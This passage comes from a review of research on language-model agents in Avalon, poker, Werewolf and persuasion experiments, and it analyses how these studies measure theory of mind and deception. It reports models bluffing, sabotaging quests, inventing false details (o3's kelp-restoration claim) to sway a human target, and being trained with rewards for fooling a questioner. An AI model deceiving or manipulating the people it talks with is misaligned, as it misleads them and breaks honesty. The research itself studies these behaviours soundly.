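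The language model contributes what it notices in the conversation. It reads the chat and GRAIL's current belief about a player, and answers whether that belief should be higher, lower or the same. The answer sets the starting probability for the next calculation:

- higher: 0.5 + β;
- lower: 0.5 − β;
- the same: 0.5.

The number β controls how much the chat counts, and it grows as the game goes on. After the first round, GRAIL approves a team only if it estimates that every member is more likely good than evil. The language model then writes messages that fit these estimates.

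Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL's beliefs about players' roles as first-order theory of mind, though strictly such beliefs are zero-order. GRAIL plays only on the good side. The researchers say that deceiving other players, or playing Merlin, would require second-order beliefs, which they leave to future work.

Against evil teams run by ReCon, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, GRAIL won 68% of 60 games, barely more than DeepSeek-R1's 65%. Its main advantage was that it generated less than a tenth as much text. Against human evil players, GRAIL's teams won 10 of 15 games, and teams with o4-mini in its place won 4 of 15. The difference is suggestive for such a small study (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes also distinguished teams without evil players from teams with them better than human players' votes did.

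The ablation is more useful than those in the poker papers because it separates the calculation from the language model. The full agent did best over 40 games per version. With the graph alone, the agent won 75% of games even with the smallest language model (8 billion parameters). When it relied only on the language model's judgment, its results got much worse as the model got smaller. Tracking public events therefore seems to matter more than interpreting what people say, at least against other language models.

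Another test supports this: as the chat was given more weight, GRAIL's belief accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.76 with the 8-billion-parameter model but stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 with a 405-billion-parameter model. The chat made a bigger difference in games against people, perhaps because human liars leave more clues in their speech or fewer in their votes.

Calculating beliefs separately may also protect an agent from persuasion. Rahimirad and colleagues' agent without the graph won less often on the 405-billion-parameter model than on the 70-billion-parameter one. In the chat logs, good players gave in when evil players simply said they should be on the team.

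### Training a detector on nested beliefs

Saad and colleagues come closest to testing second-order beliefs in Avalon, but they too test only detection. AVCORP, released in November 2026, contains 250 artificial games, each with three good and two evil players. Software set the teams, votes and quest results. Language models then wrote the discussion, with instructions to use particular tactics, such as shifting blame or exaggerating a contribution.

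One good player, the Investigator, produces a reasoning trace after each round. These traces are the reasoning examples described earlier. In each one, the Investigator considers how each player's behaviour would make sense if they were good or evil, and rates how suspicious they are. It includes second-order beliefs only for strong suspects. In one game, for example, it infers that a suspect is counting on ambiguity to delay an accusation. The trace ends with a public statement and a list of suspected evil players.

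Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to produce these traces, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. In some runs, it also learned to label each speaker's tactic. They tested the resulting detectors on 25 artificial games kept out of training and on 20 games between people, which included special roles such as Merlin. The table shows how often a detector named both evil players and nobody else at the end. Figures for detectors trained on traces alone are averages of three runs.

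| Detector | Artificial games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for traces | 24% | 40% |
| Untrained, asked for traces and tactics | 48% | 20% |
| Trained on traces, original rewards | 33% | 30% |
| Trained on traces and tactics, original rewards | 48% | 20% |
| Trained on traces, revised rewards | 64% | 40% |
| Trained on traces and tactics, revised rewards | 72% | 35% |

The best detector solved 18 of the 25 artificial games, matching Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly beating GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 16. On human games, training didn't consistently improve the final verdict, but it did improve judgments during the game. A score that combines how many evil players a detector finds with how many of its accusations are correct rose from 0.46 to 0.60 for traces alone, and from 0.43 to 0.58 for traces with tactics.

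These results show that the training helps, but they can't isolate the effect of nested beliefs because all eight training runs included them. That would require a comparison with a detector trained on the same traces with the second-order beliefs deleted.

The gain from Saad and colleagues' revised rewards seems to have come from training the model to identify evil players correctly, not from a better reward for modelling their intentions. The revision added checks on whether the model judged each player's role correctly in its trace and whether evil players drew more suspicion than good ones. With traces alone, this raised the success rate on artificial games from 33% to 64%. The reward for second-order beliefs stayed the same, and it didn't depend on the players' true roles.

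The weaker results with people may also mean that the detectors learned quirks of machine-written dialogue. An evil player in AVCORP follows an assigned tactic when speaking, and a model could learn to recognise the wording without inferring the plan behind it.

### How many of the tests measure deception?

None of the main results from these six projects measures deception. Four measure overall playing strength, and the two from Avalon measure how well good players identify or beat evil ones.

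| System | What it models | Main measure | Test of the belief component |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyEvol-Agent | Opponent's habits and card | Chips won | Removes all beliefs; result within the margin of error |
| SAGE | Opponent's style | Average result per game | Removes the style belief; little effect except in Goofspiel |
| ToolPoker | Likely cards, from a solver | Chips won | None |
| PokerSkill | What players usually hold | Loss to GTOWizard | None |
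| GRAIL | Players' roles | Good side's wins, accuracy of votes | Separates the graph from the language model |
| AVCORP detectors | Roles, beliefs and intentions | Evil players identified | None for second-order beliefs |

GRAIL provides the best evidence that a belief component helps, but its beliefs are about players' roles, and they help it resist deception. The poker agents bluff, and Yu and Feng list bluffing and deceiving among their agent's human-like skills. But neither Yu and Feng nor Chen and colleagues count how often a bluff made an opponent fold a better hand.

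Deception would have been easiest to measure in Liar's Dice, where every claim is either true or false and the opponent either challenges it or lets it pass, but Chen and colleagues report only wins and average results. They also print ten examples of SAGE's decisions in the game. Nine are claims about the dice, and in eight of those SAGE's own dice guaranteed that the claim was true. In one of the eight, SAGE expected a cautious opponent to keep raising instead of challenging, so it made a low, true claim and waited for the opponent to raise too far. This belief about the opponent's style helped SAGE win that game without lying.

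## Do models deceive as well without being told to model others?

Language models bluff, build trust and persuade people without being told to consider what others believe. In the one direct comparison below, adding such an instruction barely changed a model's overall success at fooling its target, although it helped when the target already knew enough to catch a lie. The other studies don't show whether the models reasoned about others' beliefs anyway.

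### Poker agents that kept notes

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas Hold'em against one another for 100 hands a session. Each player started with 10,000 chips, 100 times the larger forced bet. Lin and Hou varied two things:

- Memory: agents could write notes to a file between hands and read them later, or had orders not to create or open any files.
- Poker advice: agents received guidance on odds, position and starting hands, or only an instruction to play poker and track opponents.

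They ran five sessions with each of the four combinations, and all three players in a session had the same one.

Within seven hands, the agents with memory were typically writing labels for one another, such as "aggressive player". By hands 8 to 15, they were predicting what an opponent would do in a particular situation, and by hands 14 to 20, many were describing how the opponent saw them. One wrote that its bluffs would work because an opponent knew it played cautiously. Suspicion-Agent needed a second-order prompt to produce such thoughts, but these agents produced them without one, although some were instructed to track opponents.

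Lin and Hou divide bluffs into two kinds. In a simple bluff, the agent raises with a weak hand. In a model-based bluff, it does so because its model of the opponent predicts a fold.

| Memory | Poker advice | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a model-based bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

They conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind, and that only agents with memory deceive based on a model of their opponent.

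### Why the agents without memory scored zero

The definition of a model-based bluff nearly guarantees the zeros in the table, because an agent that keeps no model of its opponent can't cite one as the reason for a bluff.

Lin and Hou's other main measure has the same problem. Claude graded the agents' memory files from 0, for no mention of a particular opponent, to 5, for a description of how the opponent sees the agent. GPT-4o graded a sample of 127 and gave the same grade 79.5% of the time, so the grades seem fairly reliable. But agents without memory had no files to grade, so one of them could have noticed mid-hand that an opponent folded too often and still scored 0.

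Lin and Hou acknowledge that one group of agents was allowed to write notes and the other was forbidden to. But they argue that agents must need notes that persist, because the memoryless agents had equivalent information about the game in their context and still developed no models of their opponents. To test this, they suggest prompting agents to reflect on their opponents without letting them keep the reflections.

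Simple bluffs are a fairer comparison, and memory had no consistent effect on them. Among agents given poker advice, those with memory made more simple bluffs than those without. Among agents not given advice, those with memory made slightly fewer. Memory may still have increased the total amount of bluffing, depending on whether the model-based bluffs also count as simple ones. With advice, agents with memory bluffed in somewhere between 25% and 43% of hands, compared with 14% for agents without memory. Without advice, agents with memory bluffed in somewhere between 16% and 28% of hands, compared with 20% for agents without memory.

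These rates count attempts, and Lin and Hou don't report how often each kind of bluff worked. They describe one successful bluff, in which an agent noted that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" (the round after the fourth shared card), then raised with a nine and a six in three successive rounds until Doyle folded. A player can also bluff profitably without such a note by following one of the equilibrium strategies described earlier.

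### Did the notes help the agents play?

The notes were not very accurate. Of 56 labels that agents gave their opponents, 55.4% matched the direction in which the opponent's play differed from the average, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.50). All three players were the same model, so there may have been few lasting differences to find. Lin and Hou point out that agents used stronger language about opponents whose play differed more from the average (a correlation of 0.36). The agents may have noticed which opponents played unusually without reliably identifying how their play differed.

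An inaccurate note can still affect an agent's decisions. For 43 agent-opponent pairs, Lin and Hou compared the agent's raises, bet sizes and folds before and after it first labelled the opponent. The average shift was 0.51, versus 0.27 for memoryless agents before and after an arbitrary point. They call the difference a large effect, though it was not significant in a Wilcoxon test (p = 0.26).

The timing of the labels could explain some of the difference. Suppose an agent raises 30% of the time throughout a session and first labels an opponent after 5 hands. The standard error of the difference between its raise rates before and after is

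√(0.3 × 0.7 / 5 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 95) = 0.21.

The standard error is only 0.09 if the split comes after 50 hands, so an early split makes steady play look more than twice as changeable. Labels usually appeared within the first seven hands. Splitting the memoryless sessions at the same hands would remove this problem.

Lin and Hou also report a larger gap between the richest and poorest player with memory. Among agents with advice, the gap averaged 45,246 chips with memory and 22,535 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The first figure is hard to explain, because the three players started with only 30,000 chips between them. They would have needed to buy more chips during the session, yet Lin and Hou describe players being eliminated. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play when all three players have the same memory and advice, since one player's gain is another's loss.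 Pitting agents with memory against agents without it would have tested whether the notes were useful.

Agents with memory and advice followed a standard chart of cautious, aggressive play in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents with advice alone. Lin and Hou interpret the departures as attempts to exploit particular opponents. But they concede that the chart is too cautious for a three-player game, so departing from it could simply be better poker.

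### Building trust in repeated games of Avalon

In Ellawela's Avalon experiments with GPT-5.1, agents carry memory from one game to the next. After each game, the agents learn everyone's role, assess their own play and write an observation about every other player. Before the next game, each agent receives its last three self-assessments and its accumulated observations.

The 188 games consist of a run of 50 with the same five players, 120 at tables of five to ten players (half with memory and half without), and 18 that vary how long the model reasons. The prompts have no separate step for inferring beliefs, but they do tell evil players to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy".

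In the run of 50 games, agents cited past behaviour 105 times in their discussions. After 20 games, Ellawela identified the two players the others had described most favourably and the two they had described least favourably. In the later games, the first pair joined 46% more approved teams than the second, or 38% more excluding the times they chose themselves. The run had only one group of five players, so some other difference between them could explain the gap.

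Avalon deals new roles each game, so an evil player could exploit a good reputation earned in earlier games. One agent warned that relying on past games "can be a trap if either of you rolled evil this time". Ellawela doesn't measure how often evil players used a good reputation to get onto a team and sabotage it. In the games with five to ten players, evil won 40 of 60 with memory and 48 of 60 without it. The difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.15), but there is no sign that memory helped evil more than good.

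Reasoning for longer did seem to make evil players more patient. As described earlier, they let early quests succeed far more often at medium or high effort than at low effort. The difference is unlikely to be chance, even against Ellawela's wider figure of 36% for low effort (p ≈ 0.01). The average decision took 7.5 seconds at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high, but high-effort players were no more patient than medium-effort ones.

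An evil player could follow this strategy without thinking much about what others believe. In a five-player game, the first and third quests have teams of two. If one of those quests fails, there are only two suspects, so "don't sabotage a team of two" is a sensible rule. In Ellawela's main example, the evil player Eve supports exactly those two quests before sabotaging a later one.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a game where the simple rule fails. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) proposes adding a Jester, who wins by being voted out. Players then can't just vote against whoever looks most suspicious, because they must also work out what that person wants.

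Longer reasoning also gave the evil players no visible advantage. At each level of reasoning effort, the good players completed three quests in three or four of the six games, forcing the Assassin to guess Merlin's identity. All the players in a game reasoned for equally long, so the good players may have become harder to fool as the evil ones became more careful.

On other tests, too, more reasoning doesn't reliably help models understand others' beliefs. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind questions than similar models without extended reasoning, and longer reasoning often accompanied wrong answers. The extra reasoning effort in Avalon may have improved the agents' planning more than their understanding of what others thought.

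### Persuading people without asking what they think

A model can influence people even when it fails a test that requires planning around their beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the school budget, student choice and animal welfare, so there are nine facts about their effects.

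The persuader knows all nine facts, and the target lacks four of them. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader has to choose which facts to share. The persuader sees what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but has to find this out in the hidden condition.

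In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it. Guessing rarely works against such a target. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two would spoil the attempt and five make no difference. If a persuader states n facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of success is

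(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

The other two experiments used human targets, who played a role with assigned values in the second experiment and acted on their own in the third. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

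| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 far outperformed people when it could see the target's beliefs and values, but did no better than chance when it had to discover them. It was therefore good at choosing which facts to state, but weak at getting the information it needed. When the beliefs and values were hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and stated 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts.

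o3 did well with human targets in the hidden condition, even though it asked fewer questions. When the targets had assigned values, it asked 0.4 questions per game and succeeded 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games.

Unlike the program, people volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. When two options looked equally good, people could choose the persuader's proposal, whereas the program kept its earlier choice. In the third experiment, people could also change their minds about what mattered to them, which the program couldn't do.

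People who were persuaded were usually not misled. In the second experiment, people's choices were never worse for their assigned values than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better. The 94% in the third experiment is less certain than it looks because it represents 17 of only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded 65 others in which the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. But o3's advantage over human persuaders in the revealed condition remained significant when they included those games.

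They also caution that o3's failure against the program might reflect trouble with multi-step planning or an unusually unhelpful partner, as well as a lack of reasoning about beliefs.

### From persuasion to deception

o3 invented details in some of its arguments. In one game about ocean energy, the task specified only how each proposal would affect energy production, marine life and coastal income. When the target asked how Proposal B would help marine life, o3 described equipment that acts as an artificial reef and claimed that 2% of revenue would pay for kelp and coral restoration. The target eventually chose B.

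It isn't clear whether o3 intended to deceive, but it could invent such details without working out what this particular person believed. The claims only had to sound plausible to someone who couldn't check them. An evil Avalon player could likewise give a believable reason for a vote without modelling each listener. This is riskier when a listener knows something that contradicts the story.

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests that situation. One model tries to find out where in a company an employee works, and another tries to send it away with a wrong answer. The questioner may already know part of the answer, such as the employee's division, in which case a lie about the division would expose the deception. The deceiver succeeds only if the questioner ends the conversation satisfied, holds a false belief and has learned nothing true. This measures deception directly,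 unlike the win rates and chip totals used to evaluate ReCon and Suspicion-Agent.

The questioner was Gemini 3 Flash, and the deceiver was Qwen3-14B with different instructions. The figures for questioners with no prior knowledge are calculated from the other two columns. Those columns imply that the questioner had some prior knowledge in 96 of the 150 conversations in each test.

| Instructions to the deceiver | Questioner knows part of the answer | Questioner knows none of it | All conversations |
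|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead the questioner | 4.2% | about 96% | 37.3% |
| Estimate the questioner's beliefs, then mislead it | 13.2% | about 77% | 36.0% |
| The same, with the questioner's true knowledge supplied | 59.4% | about 83% | 68.0% |

Asking the model to estimate beliefs helped in the harder cases but seems to have hurt in the easier ones, where almost any consistent lie would work. The belief question may not account for all of the benefit in the harder cases, because the longer prompt also contained notes on strategy. Without those notes, the overall success rate fell from 36% to 28%.

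Telling the model what the questioner knew helped far more than asking it to estimate this. Qwen3-14B correctly identified what the questioner knew in only 36% of conversations. Stronger models given the belief prompt also had trouble with questioners that knew part of the answer. Gemini 3 Pro fooled 34.4% of them, and GPT-5.4 fooled 26.7%. When Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the questioner's true knowledge, its overall success rate rose from 58.7% to 99.3%, so it could use an accurate belief very well but often failed to form one.

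In an early version of the task, the questioner had no list of possible answers and couldn't check what it was told. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash both fooled it every time. Modelling the target therefore matters most when the target knows enough to catch a lie. In Avalon, modelling would be more useful for deceiving Merlin or Percival than for deceiving a Loyal Servant, who starts the game knowing only their own role.

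### Would a stronger prompt help?

Reminding a model to ask about beliefs may not be enough. In an earlier version of the persuasion experiment in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts with o1-preview, a predecessor of o3. It succeeded about 20% of the time in the hidden condition, and a hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't improve this. Showing it a successful game raised the rate to 60%, and making it choose between asking a question and stating a fact on each turn raised it to 80%.

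Each prompt was tested in only 20 games, but the gain from the last one is large. It suggests that o1-preview could use the target's answers once the format prompted it to ask for them. Models without extended reasoning also asked more questions, in some cases in every game, but didn't persuade the target more often. A module that gets a model to consider beliefs can therefore still fail if the model can't use them.

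Explicit prompts did help smaller models in Werewolf, but they were tested only on the good side, which has to find the traitors. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt had the models keep explicit beliefs about other players' roles, and another had them plan how to influence what others believed or did. Together, the prompts raised the good side's win rate by 3 to 13 percentage points. The influence prompt alone reduced Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, perhaps because the model was persuading others to vote against the wrong people.

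### Learning to deceive from results

Training can improve deception by rewarding its effects. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf. The Minion knows who the Werewolf is and tries to turn the vote against someone else. The reward depended on how the other players voted, so the model could learn which messages worked without being graded on how well it understood the other players' beliefs.

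After training, the other players voted for the Minion's chosen victim more often with all five models. The increase was 28.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. Four repeats with Qwen2.5-7B gave gains of 7 to 26 points. The other players were ordinary language models that didn't learn from the games, so the Minion may have found messages that exploit their habits, much like the black-box manipulation that Alon and colleagues describe.

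Rewarding deception can also teach a model to track beliefs. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with rewards only for fooling the questioner. After training, it fooled questioners who knew part of the answer 34.4% of the time, up from 13.2%, and correctly identified what they knew in 49% of conversations, up from 36%. When rewarded only for correct identification, the model fooled them 40.6% of the time. Both versions were still prompted to estimate beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to do this without being asked.
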